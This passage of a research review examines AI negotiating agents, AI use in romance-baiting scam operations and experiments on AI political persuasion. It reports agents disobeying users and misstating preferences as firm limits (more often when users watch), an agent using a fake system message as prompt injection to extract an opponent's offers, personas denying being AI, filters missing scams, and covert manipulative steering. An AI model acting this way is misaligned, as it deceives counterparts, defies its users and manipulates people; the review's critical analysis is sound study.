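The evidence that dominance helps is less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. Dominant agents claimed more value in completed deals over the chair and the employment contract, but not clearly more over the table or the rental contract. When failed negotiations are included, dominance clearly raised an agent's gain only for the chair.

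MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes some entrants that combined the two styles. The instructions for one agent, "Therapist 2.0", read "You aren't a negotiator, you're a therapist" but also told it to use whatever it learned from listening to get as much as possible out of the deal. It used rapport to extract information, and it did well on both value and satisfaction. Another agent, "The Art of the Deal", was instructed to treat winning as the only thing that mattered. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled even to claim value.

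The overall winner, "NegoMate", worked through its goals, limits and likely trade-offs before each negotiation and hid this reasoning from the other side. Another strong agent, "Inject+Voss", used *prompt injection*, slipping instructions to another AI system into ordinary text. It sent what looked like a system message asking its opponent to list three offers, from opening to final, and promised that it would not see the answer, which it then used to bargain. It was one of the best agents at claiming value but ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction.

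The contest didn't assign warmth at random, which limits what it can show about causes. For example, people who write warm instructions may also write clearer ones. Warmth and dominance together explained no more than about 1% of the variation in what agents earned from one negotiation to the next, so an agent's style is a poor predictor of how any single negotiation will go. Among the 157 entrants who competed in both rounds, average warmth fell and dominance rose after they saw their preliminary results, which suggests they didn't see warmth as the way to win.

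The contest helps explain why studies of human negotiators conflict. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) cites one study in which friendly messages led to worse prices, and another in which displays of positive emotion closed more deals and won concessions. In a third, agreeable and outgoing people did worse when haggling over a fixed sum but not when there was value to create. If warmth mainly keeps talks from collapsing, it will look harmful in experiments where nearly everyone reaches a deal and useful in those where talks often fail. That would also fit *Schmooze or Lose*, in which a friendly phone call improved the results of email negotiations.

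Vaccaro and Curhan propose to settle such questions by setting an agent's warmth and dominance directly, for example at 50 out of 100 each, and testing every combination against different partners. This would remove the contest's main weakness. They concede that an increase in warmth from 60 to 70 may not equal one from 70 to 80, and that results may vary with the underlying model.

### How models haggle over a house

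Shah and colleagues compared people with four small OpenAI models on the house sale, and had each model play both buyer and seller 100 times. People settled at a median of $230,000, the midpoint. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000, which left the seller with no gain. The other two models settled at $226,300 and $228,500. Model sellers often revealed their lowest acceptable price early, despite instructions not to.

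To compare how the two groups made concessions, the researchers fitted a curve to each party's offers:

*y* = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*)

Here *y* is the offer at turn *x*, and tanh is a function that stays nearly flat, climbs steeply and then flattens again. The value of *d* sets the price around which the offers move, *b* is half the total distance they can cover, *a* is how abruptly they move, and *c* shifts the steep part earlier or later. The steep part lasts about 1.32/|*a*| turns. Dividing that by the total number of turns, *T*, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the paper's rigidity index:

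rigidity = 1 − 1.32 / (|*a*| × *T*)

Human buyers scored 0.64 for rigidity, making most of their concessions in about a third of the conversation and holding firm for the rest. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008 as a buyer because it conceded steadily throughout. As a seller, however, GPT-4o-mini was slightly more rigid than people (0.74 against 0.72).

The paper also concludes that models "anchor" at the extremes. Its figures show that the models' offers as buyers clustered around the seller's limit, not that they opened there. An *anchor* normally means an opening offer, and the paper describes *d* that way in one place, but *d* is the centre of the curve. For people, *d* was $230,500 for buyers and $229,500 for sellers. If these were opening offers, buyers would have started above sellers and had nothing left to discuss.

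The models were also bad at using an advantage. When the buyer had a strong alternative and no time pressure, GPT-o4-mini settled at a median of $235,000, the worst price for the buyer in the zone of agreement. Removing the description of the house and its neighbourhood from the prompt lowered the median to $225,000, the best price for the buyer in that zone.

Shah and colleagues tested four small models from one company, which can't support their inference that bargaining ability doesn't improve with better models. Newer work also contradicts it in part. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 supply-chain negotiations in which each agent lacked some of the other's information. The models reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations, but they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in an equilibrium between two perfectly calculating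 bargainers. The delay wasted between 21% and 34% of the possible gain, depending on how costly waiting was.

Knowing which company made a model was more useful for predicting which side would gain than knowing the model's capability rank. Among models from the same company, though, a stronger model can have a clear advantage, as it did in a marketplace trial with real goods.

### A marketplace where agents did the haggling

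Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports a trial with 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco. In December 2025, the AI model Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what price, and in what style. Each person got $100 to spend. Agents then posted listings and haggled on the office messaging system, with no human able to step in. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people handed over the actual goods, including a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

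Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market in which no goods were exchanged. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Opus 4.5, its best at the time. This random assignment makes the comparison between models much stronger than the one in the contest, because the same person with the same belongings could be given either model.

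People represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each difference is about an eighth of the mean price, $20.05. One person's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

The cost of a weaker agent is smaller in some other tests. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had agents buy and sell consumer goods and found that buyers with a weak model paid roughly 2% more than buyers in deals between two strong ones, a difference that still matters for an expensive purchase such as a car. The gap may be smaller because phones and similar goods have well-known prices, which leaves less to haggle over than with a broken bike.

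People didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. After the trial, participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair (4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale from 1 to 7). Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. This split could be due to chance, but 28 people are too few to rule out a moderate preference for Opus.

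The fairness ratings are weaker evidence than they look. The scale ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other, with 4 in the middle. If the two ends stood for the buyer and the seller, deals unfair to Haiku's buyers and deals unfair to its sellers would cancel out in the average. Still, real customers might miss the loss. They would see only one set of results, while participants in this trial could compare all four, so someone who sold a bike for $38 would not know that another agent would have got $65.

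Telling agents to be aggressive did little to improve their deals. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their higher asking prices, and aggressive buyers paid no less. However, participants chose their own instructions and were trading with colleagues. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that the level of patience the developer specified accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the two sides split the gain, although the best level depended on the model and the role. An instruction to "negotiate hard" may be too vague to change an agent's offers, whereas an instruction about how willing it is to wait affects whether it accepts one.

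The trial is small, and Anthropic, which sells both models, benefits from the finding that the more expensive one gets better deals. The finding is also awkward for the company because it suggests that people who can't afford the better model will unknowingly lose money to those who can.

### The cost of an AI label

Everyone in these markets knew that everyone else had an agent. When only some parties have one, the others may treat them worse. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) put 2,234 people into groups of three to divide 12 points in each of ten rounds. Any two players could make a deal and leave out the third. All the players were people, but each saw the others labelled "Human" or "AI" and didn't know their own label.

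In mixed groups, players labelled AI earned an average of £0.725 a round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by those labelled human. Some of the gap arose because AI-labelled players were left out of agreements more often (they took part in 83.5%, compared with 88.2% for human-labelled players), but most of it came from worse terms within agreements. Human-labelled players who faced one opponent of each kind opened by offering 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI".

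Some groups read that the AI acted independently, and others that it acted for a human who would receive the earnings, a comparison especially relevant to people who might use an agent. The penalty was almost the same, at £0.160 for the independent AI and £0.148 for the AI acting for a human. The study wasn't quite precise enough to rule out a small difference, but it found no sign that people penalize an AI system less when it acts for a person.

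Every decision came from a human, so the labels alone must have caused the gap. The players moved a marker on a grid and couldn't talk, so they couldn't try to win each other over. In conversation, a warm agent might reduce the penalty. An agent might also avoid it by hiding that it is an AI, which gives companies a motive to resist disclosure rules.

People and models may also bargain differently for reasons unrelated to labels. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), groups of LLMs and groups drawn from 216 people made similar total gains in the same trading game. The LLMs made cautious offers and accepted most of what they received, while people asked for more and faced more rejections. Similar totals can obscure a weakness, because an agent that accepts most offers does well with similar agents but may do badly against a person who has noticed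 the habit.

### Bluffs, lies and agents that ignore their users

A house seller who says "I couldn't go below $232,000" when their limit is $225,000 is bluffing, and most buyers expect it. Inventing a rival offer is different because the buyer may reasonably take it as fact. Shah and colleagues found such invented alternatives in 7% of GPT-o4-mini's negotiations, 5% of GPT-4.1-nano's and 3% of people's. The models were not dramatically worse than people on this measure, and they invented alternatives more often when the prompt gave them less background.

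A user may not want their agent to bluff. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) describes a user who called their target a strong preference and told the agent not to invent a stricter limit. The agent disobeyed and misled the other side by calling the target "non-negotiable". Agents presented a user's flexible preferences as firm limits in 2.92% of negotiations when they worked alone and in 17.35% when the user took part. This tactic was only weakly correlated with better results (median correlation 0.08).

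The increase when users are present is odd if the aim is a better deal. Perhaps the agent is putting on a show of toughness for the user, as a human lawyer might for a client in the room. This is speculation, but if it is right, users who watch their agents will see more fighting without getting much more money.

Agents also make mistakes in the other direction. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* recounts a test in which a buyer had $500 for an iPhone that usually cost $1,000. The agent negotiated the price down to $900 and accepted, which it might have reported as a $100 saving. In Anthropic's market, an agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog claimed it had replied slowly because it was busy moving into a new home. The story was harmless, but nobody had asked for it, and it resembles the family that the chatbot Jessie invented.

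Some users want an agent that deceives. Young, writing for the British Psychological Society about research on people who delegate bargaining to a bot, reports that many wanted the bot to be fair at first but accepted deception after facing tough opponents. The researchers suggested designing bots to become more deceptive when the other side is tough, because honest ones might leave their users dissatisfied. Customers may buy such bots, but that is a poor reason to sell them. If both sides' agents respond to toughness with lies, neither side can believe what the other's agent says about its priorities, and the trades that create value become harder to find.

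### Coaching the person instead

An AI system can also help someone bargain without speaking for them. In *ACE*, Shea, Kallala and colleagues (2024) built a coach from transcripts of negotiations between business students and a list of mistakes that experts found in them. The coach points out a user's mistakes and suggests better wording. People who received its feedback improved more between two practice negotiations than those who received none.

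A coach avoids several of the problems above. The person hears every offer, so an agent can't overspend their budget, and there is no AI counterparty to penalise. However, coaching takes up the user's time, which many people want an agent to save. Users may also learn the wrong lessons from practising against software that accepts offers a person would refuse.

### When rapport is fair in a bargain

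Friendliness between declared opponents is easy to justify, because a buyer who chats with a seller about the weather still knows that the seller wants a high price.

"Therapist 2.0" is harder to judge, because it was instructed to gain information by listening and then use it against the speaker. Whether that is objectionable depends partly on what there is to bargain over. When a landlord's agent learns that a tenant cares more about the moving date than about parking, it can offer the date in exchange for something else, and both sides may gain. But if price is the only issue, the most useful thing a sympathetic listener can learn is how much the other person can afford, and that person loses every dollar the listener gains from knowing it.

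A shopper who is nervous about buying her first road bike and has saved $1,200 might ask a store's AI assistant for help. If she knows that the assistant works for the store and can adjust the price, she can keep her budget to herself, as she would with a human salesperson. But if she thinks it is a neutral adviser, she tells it the most she would pay so that it can give her useful advice. Its sympathy then encourages her to reveal information she would have kept from an opponent.

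None of these bargaining experiments put people in the shopper's position. In the contest and the marketplace, both sides knew that the other agent was bargaining against them, and in the labelling experiment the players knew they were competing for points. Because nobody had mistaken an opponent for an adviser, the experiments are weak evidence about misplaced trust, though they are good evidence about price.

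## Interviews with scam workers and a week-long trial of AI trust-building

Romance-baiting scams depend on the victim mistaking an opponent for a friend or future spouse. The bargaining experiments left out this kind of misplaced trust. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who had worked in these scams, then ran a trial in which an AI agent and a person each spent a week trying to win the same stranger's trust.

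Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed five victims and 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia. Of the insiders, 115 had done low-level work, and most of those were survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, and took notes instead of recordings to keep them safe. The sample is large for such a secretive business, but it isn't random, and several of the insiders could have worked in the same places.

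### Hook, Line and Sinker

Gressel and colleagues divide the scam into three stages, which they call Hook, Line and Sinker.

In the Hook, workers contact strangers in bulk, for example with a text that seems meant for someone else. During the first few conversations they collect the person's age, job, city, family background, daily schedule and investment experience, and the team decides whether to continue. It wants people who have money and seem lonely, responsive and not very sceptical.

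Workers then ask promising targets to move to an encrypted app, as many of ChatterBox's scammers did. One trafficked worker said this was to get away from a platform with strict rules. The worker also persuaded targets to delete their dating apps as a sign of a serious relationship, when the actual reason was that the gang expected to lose its own dating accounts soon.

In the Line stage, scammers build trust through daily messages over weeks or months. A Malaysian survivor described training in how to give the target "emotional value". Another survivor played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. Most men wouldn't ask much about that job, and it made the character look as if she didn't need their money. Scammers also send small orders that sound like affection, such as "Be good and go to bed obediently!", which get the target used to complying.

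One victim told the researchers about refusing to invest for a long time because it seemed risky. The scammer praised this caution, apologised for causing any discomfort, and suggested that the victim help manage his own account instead. Then he began to talk about moving to the same city and building a life together. He persuaded the victim by changing how the victim felt about him, without giving any evidence that the investment was safe.

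The theft takes place in the Sinker stage. Senior staff take over the conversation and bring the victim onto a fake investment platform, which shows impressive gains and at first pays out small withdrawals. They then press the victim for larger sums. When the victim tries to take the money out, the scammers invent fees or freeze the account.

### How much of the work is conversation

The researchers mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using floor plans that trafficking victims sketched and staffing numbers that personnel staff confirmed. About 260 people in the division (87%) worked on the Hook and the Line. The remaining 13% handled the Sinker, management, money laundering and technical work.

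The paper's abstract generalizes this to all "scam labor", but one division isn't enough evidence for that. The basic way of splitting the work does seem common, since 127 of the 145 insiders described systematic hand-offs. It also doesn't follow that software could replace 87% of the workforce, because some of these workers make short video calls and others may be needed to deal with targets who behave unexpectedly.

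The interviews support the worry that workers could be punished when a decoy succeeds. Workers faced threats of violence for missing quotas, and one team's leaders reported people to a "punishment team". One insider's employer charged for "breathing seaside air", and another insider's family paid $40,000 to get the insider out of Myanmar.

### What scammers use ChatGPT for

The researchers began asking about AI in their interviews in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they spoke to from then on reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to polish the tone of messages, translate, and draft replies based on a victim's earlier messages. One worker who spoke no English relied on it completely and liked being able to ask for different emotional tones. Managers, fearing government surveillance, told workers to avoid Chinese models.

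All 34 workers used ChatGPT, but they weren't a random sample, so this shows only that the practice was routine in the operations they came from. In a random sample, the same result would imply that over 90% of such workers used it. *The Industrialization of Messaging Scams in the LLM Era* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) calls the practice "routine, institutionalized". That paper also reports 145 insider interviews, now dated 2022 to 2026, so it seems to describe largely the same evidence and shouldn't count as a second study.

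Automation was less common. Fewer than 35% of the 34 described any one kind of trial under way, such as a model writing opening messages or helping one worker answer several victims at once. The researchers received no reports of an AI agent running the whole Line stage. Insiders said this was mainly because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model. That barrier looks temporary, since ChatterBox's language model was cheap to run, although it was one of the Chinese models that scam managers distrust.

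Insiders expected people to keep running the Sinker. This stage is short, and a mistake can waste weeks of work, so syndicates give it to their most skilled people. They have to improvise, read the victim's emotions and respond to resistance, while also running the fake platform and moving the money. Gressel and colleagues agree, but this is in tension with their prediction that "end-to-end automation" will follow as costs fall. The evidence better supports a forecast that software will build the victim's trust but people will still carry out the theft.

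They also expect police pressure on compounds to push syndicates towards AI, because software doesn't need housing as workers do. So far the compounds seem to have moved instead. Satellite images show at least 25 new compounds deep inside Myanmar since a crackdown in late 2025, according to reporting by the Associated Press and the documentary programme FRONTLINE in ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026).

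The same investigation found that scammers had moved beyond copying and pasting from ChatGPT to using specialised software, which developers built with American models, chiefly ChatGPT and Gemini. The software works across dozens of languages and monitors the workers. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man trafficked to Myanmar, used it to play a 28-year-old Singaporean woman called Ella. His supervisors carried electric batons and gave him four days to make each victim fall in love. He chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift, and records he smuggled out show about 50,000 targets in one month.

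That is over 1,600 new people a day, so most could have received only a few messages. Still, no one could write to 100 people in many languages without help. AI made this coerced worker far more productive, which gives a syndicate less reason to let him go.

### A week with two partners

The trial tested whether an AI agent could do the Line stage alone. Gressel and colleagues recruited volunteers from a university community and its wider networks and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a university staff member with six hours of training, and the other was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. Nobody told the volunteers that one partner was an AI.

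Both partners followed a week-long plan based on scammers' playbooks, but the conversations stayed platonic. The AI agent's plan began with icebreakers and hobbies. On the fourth day the agent claimed to be ill, to draw sympathy, and on the fifth it mentioned helping a friend with an app. On the last day each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, instead of the fake investment platform a real scammer would recommend.

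Of the 32 people who started the main study, 22 finished and rated both partners on three established scales, one of which has two parts. The effect size below is the average difference between the two partners' ratings, divided by how much that difference varied from person to person. The paper labels it *r*, the usual symbol for a correlation, but the values match this measure, Cohen's *d*. All the differences favour the AI.

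| Measure | What one of its statements asks about | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Being able to talk freely to the partner | 0.004 | 0.70 |
| Connection | Feeling less lonely after talking | 0.020 | 0.54 |
| Reliableness | Counting on the partner to keep promises | 0.076 | 0.40 |
| Trust online | Feeling comfortable sharing personal details | 0.085 | 0.39 |
| Overall score | Average of the scales | 0.007 | 0.64 |

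The result is strong for a study of 22 people. A p-value of 0.007 means that if people trusted the two partners equally, a gap at least this large would appear in about seven of every thousand such studies. If the differences follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.64 implies that roughly three in four people trusted the AI more.

The advantage was clearest for feeling heard and weakest for reliability and sharing personal details. A person about to transfer their savings needs to believe that the other party will keep their word, so the scales with the clearest results may not be the most relevant to fraud. However, the victim who agreed to manage the scammer's account doubted the investment all along, and affection wore them down.

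### The compliance result is weaker

The AI agent got 46% of the volunteers (10 people) to install its app, and the human partners got 18% (4 people). The paper calls this difference significant but doesn't name a test for it, although it names one for the trust scores.

An exact test that treats the two results as coming from separate groups gives a p-value of about 0.10. But the same 22 people received both requests, so a paired test is more suitable. It counts only people who installed exactly one of the two apps, so its result depends on how many installed both, which the paper doesn't report. The p-value is 0.03 if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, 0.07 if three of them did, and 0.18 if none did. The difference reaches the usual 5% threshold only if all four installed both.

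The requests also differed, with the human partners recommending a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, each under its own pretext. The AI's persona claimed to have worked on its app, so trying it was a favour to a friend. People may be more willing to do a favour than to download a game. Having both partners recommend the same two apps, in random order, would have settled whether this mattered.

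The 46% rate isn't a forecast for real scams either. Both partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, so volunteers had good reason to think the app was safe. This probably raised both partners' rates, but it can't explain the gap between them because it applied to both. Gressel and colleagues argue that their educated volunteers were harder to fool than typical victims. That may be true, but the volunteers had also agreed to talk for a week with partners a university had vouched for.

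### Why the AI partner did better

Volunteers described the AI partner as attentive. One called the AI "a very good listener", and another found its company "almost addictive". They sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI and the rest to the person.

That imbalance makes the trust scores hard to interpret. The AI may have written better messages, or it may just have been available more and asked more questions, and people tend to feel closer to someone they have talked to at length. The difference hardly matters to a syndicate, which would be paying partly for constant availability. But a trial that held the number of messages equal would be more informative about whether a model builds rapport better than a person does.

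The human partners were also a modest standard to beat. They had two days of training and did the task as part of their regular jobs. Gressel and colleagues concede that these partners lacked a scammer's months of practice and desperate motivation. The trial did not include a group of people writing with ChatGPT's help, as all 34 of the recent insiders did, so it can't show whether a syndicate would gain anything by taking the worker out of the conversation.

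Ten people dropped out, almost a third of those who started. The paper attributes this to "non-study reasons" in one place and to "time commitment or interest" in another, but losing interest in the conversations is surely related to the study. If people who found the AI tiresome were more likely to leave, the ratings from those who stayed would be higher than the whole group's. With only 22 people left, the loss of a few such participants could have changed the result.

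### Twenty of 22 picked out the AI afterwards

Some volunteers had doubts during the week. One asked whether her partner was using AI to answer her, and accepted his explanation that he was typing between work projects. The agent also forgot a volunteer's name and introduced itself a second time, and the volunteers accepted its apologies.

After the trial, the researchers revealed that one of the two partners had been an AI and asked the volunteers which one. Of the 22 volunteers, 20 chose correctly, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. They must have noticed real differences but had no reason to act on them until someone raised the possibility. Gressel and colleagues instead attribute the result to hindsight bias, meaning that people reinterpret what they saw once they know the answer. That bias makes people overrate how obvious something was, but it doesn't help them choose the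 right partner when nobody has told them which it is. If the volunteers did notice differences, a timely warning that a new online friend could be an AI might protect people better than the trial's high trust scores suggest, though it would be less useful against a person who writes with ChatGPT.

The exit survey also asked whether knowing that the partner was an AI would have changed the volunteer's responses. This question is close to Strudler's test for manipulation, but the paper doesn't report the answers.

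An ethics board approved the deception, and the researchers screened volunteers for distress, monitored the chats and explained everything at the end. They report no harm, but one volunteer wrote afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real", which suggests that learning the truth can be upsetting even after only a week of chatting.

### Why the safeguards noticed nothing

AI companies expect their models to disclose that they are AI when someone sincerely asks. Gressel and colleagues gave the trial's persona to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7. They then asked each model five questions an ordinary person might ask, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. None of the 300 answers disclosed that the model was an AI. Newer models have since replaced all three, so this 2025 result may not hold today.

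The researchers also tested three content filters, which developers use to screen messages for harmful material. They couldn't ethically send real victims' conversations to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations that stopped before the Sinker. Three human experts checked 40% of these for realism. A conversation counted as flagged if a filter flagged even one message in it.

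| Type of conversation (250 each) | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Google Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The researchers read the flagged messages in the romance-baiting conversations and found that all of them were harmless, so every flag was a false positive. OpenAI's filter, for example, had classed a teasing remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment. Its higher rate may be due to length, since each of these conversations had at least 210 turns and any turn could be wrongly flagged.

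OpenAI's and Google's filters look for abusive language and missed the other scams as well, so their failure is little evidence about romance-baiting in particular. Meta's Llama Guard is more informative because it caught nearly all the tax scams, which rely on threats and urgency, but none of the friendly romance-baiting scams. A message asking whether someone has eaten is harmless except as part of a fraud, which depends on who sends it and what comes weeks later. A filter that reads one message at a time has no information about either.

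Reading the whole conversation should help, and Gressel and colleagues recommend looking for intimacy that grows quickly and then turns to money. Newer scam detectors take this approach. But if a person takes over at the Sinker stage, perhaps on another account, the AI company may see only the friendship. A filter strict enough to stop the scam at that point would probably also interrupt many people who are just getting to know each other.

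### What the loss figures include

Americans reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to PPC Land. For the first time, the FBI also counted complaints that mention AI, recording 22,364 with losses of $893 million. The table combines the FBI's category totals with the AI-related amounts that the security company SOCRadar takes from the same year's report.

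| Category | Reported losses | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |

The 2% for romance scams is hard to reconcile with insiders who all used ChatGPT every day. The figure is probably low because a complaint counts only if the victim mentions AI, and many victims wouldn't notice it in well-written messages from a supposed beautician. Some complaints might also be counted wrongly, for example if the victim mentions AI because the fake investment was in an AI company. The $893 million is therefore the losses in complaints where victims suspected or mentioned AI, and is a poor guide to how often scammers used it.

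No category matches romance-baiting either. The scam begins as a romance and ends as an investment, so its losses could appear under both headings. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) reports that cryptocurrency investment scams cost $7.2 billion, and that the FBI attributes them largely to Southeast Asian groups that use trafficked workers. That total includes scams with no courtship. Reported losses from romance-baiting probably lie somewhere between $929 million and $7.2 billion.

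Many scam victims never report their losses. Fortune's *What a fool I was* (2026) features a man who lost $800,000 of his retirement savings and was too ashamed to tell most of his family. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) received reports of $15.9 billion in fraud losses in 2025. It estimated that losses in 2024, including unreported cases, could have been as high as $195.9 billion, a figure that Satyam and colleagues cite.

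The Consumer Federation of America estimates that online scams and crimes cost Americans $148.2 billion in 2025, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both numbers are about seven times the FBI's. The $6.3 billion therefore looks like the FBI's AI figure scaled up to allow for unreported cases. If so, it has the same problem of depending on what victims notice.

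The trends also don't show an effect of AI on romance scams. Losses to these scams rose 22% in 2025, according to the FTC (2026), while total fraud losses reported to the agency grew slightly faster, from under $13 billion to $15.9 billion. If AI had made scammers much better at courtship, romance scam losses might have grown faster than the total. But this is weak evidence against an effect, because AI also helps with other frauds and many romance-baiting losses may be recorded as investment fraud.

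The most direct financial evidence comes from the Associated Press investigation, for which the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs found that buyers of the AI-based scam software had taken in tens of millions of dollars. Those buyers might have earned much of that without the software. Measuring what AI adds would require comparing a syndicate's takings before and after it adopted the software, and leaked records like those Koorimannil smuggled out may eventually make that possible.

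## Controlled experiments on steering people's beliefs and choices

Experiments can measure how much an AI system adds to persuasion because researchers randomly assign who talks to it. Figures on scam losses can't isolate this effect from what the scammer would have achieved without the system. However, experiments have to use small stakes and an artificial setting.

### Arguing one side of a political question

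*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a percentage scale, chatted with one of 19 LLMs instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. The chats averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

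On average, people who had the conversations moved 9.4 points further than the control group. Conversations also moved people further than a 200-word message by the same model, by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4.5.

Larger models persuaded better, but how developers trained them mattered more. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a *reward model* to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would change a person's mind most. Using it to choose replies raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. The researchers warn that people with little computing power could build strong persuaders this way. However, the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations,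 so the method requires more resources than the small model's size suggests.

*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments set in real elections in the US, Canada and Poland. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that a model favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her in about six minutes. This is more than video advertisements usually achieve but less than half the average shift in the British experiments, perhaps because people hold firmer views on presidential candidates than on most policies. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so people can change their views even when they are able to discount what they hear.

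Models may also outperform human persuaders. Akbulut and colleagues cite work by Schoenegger and others in which models persuaded better than people who had a financial incentive to succeed.

### Facts did more than personal details or listening

In the British experiments, each model received one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt, which contained only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible, moved people 8.3 points. A prompt to use facts and evidence moved them 10.6. Two prompts based on psychological research did worse than the basic one: moral reframing, which ties an argument to values the person already holds, and deep canvassing, which means asking about someone's experiences and listening without judgement.

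Hackenburg and colleagues explain this by *information density*, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. With the information prompt, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, with an uncertainty range of 0.05 to 0.99. But the researchers randomized the prompts, not the number of claims, and some of the effect may have come from claim-filled replies seeming more expert. We can be fairly sure that the information prompt worked best, but much less sure how much each claim contributed.

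Giving the model personal information added only 0.43 points on average, and never more than one point in any version. The information included people's initial opinions, their reasons for them and, in some versions, their age and politics. An assistant that has read someone's messages for a year would know much more, so this result doesn't rule out a larger effect in that case.

Among these experiments, the deep canvassing result comes closest to a test of rapport. It suggests that in a short political chat, listening adds nothing to the persuasive effect of facts and may displace them. But the test is confounded, because a model that uses its turns to ask about someone's life has fewer left for presenting evidence. A better experiment would keep the facts the same and vary only the warmth, as Vaccaro and Curhan propose for negotiation.

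The participants had also volunteered for a paid study, so they needed little persuading to stay. In the bargaining contest, warmth helped mainly by keeping the other side from walking away, and in the week-long trust trial, volunteers wrote most to the partner they found attentive. Rapport may matter more for keeping someone talking than for winning an argument, but these experiments barely measure its effect on whether people continue a conversation.

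### Too many facts to check

Prompting a model to persuade with information can make its claims less accurate. In the British experiments, an AI judge rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but the information prompt lowered the newer GPT-4o's rate from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimate that a system built from the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move people 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that inaccuracies were especially common when chatbots supported right-wing positions.

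The false claims may be a side effect of producing so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it was no more persuasive than it was with the ordinary information prompt. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test is weak evidence of how persuasive a model could be if it lied much more.

Presenting facts seems to count as rational persuasion, but nobody can check 25 claims in nine minutes, and a person who is impressed by the number of them isn't really weighing evidence. These results don't show how much of the effect came from good arguments and how much from the number of claims.

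### The Google DeepMind experiments

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the largest test of a hidden goal. Their nine experiments, one for each of three tasks in each of three countries (the US, the UK and India), included 10,101 people and used the company's model Gemini 3 Pro.

In the policy task, people gave their view on a proposal such as ending tax breaks for private schools. They could later sign a petition and donate some of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In the finance task, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a fund of large, established companies and a riskier one that invested in new technology. They could then stake a further $1 bonus on their chosen mix. In the health task, they chose between two supplements. For example, one sleeping tablet worked within 20 minutes but left 30% of users groggy the next morning, while the other was slower and gentler. They could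 also give up part of their bonus for a trial. The funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictitious.

The researchers divided participants into three groups:

- With *explicit steering*, the model had a covert goal, such as getting the person to put more money in the riskier fund, and instructions to use manipulative tactics.
- With *non-explicit steering*, the model had the covert goal but no instruction to manipulate, and its prompt told it not to deceive or invent misinformation.
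- The control group turned over cards with arguments that favoured one option.

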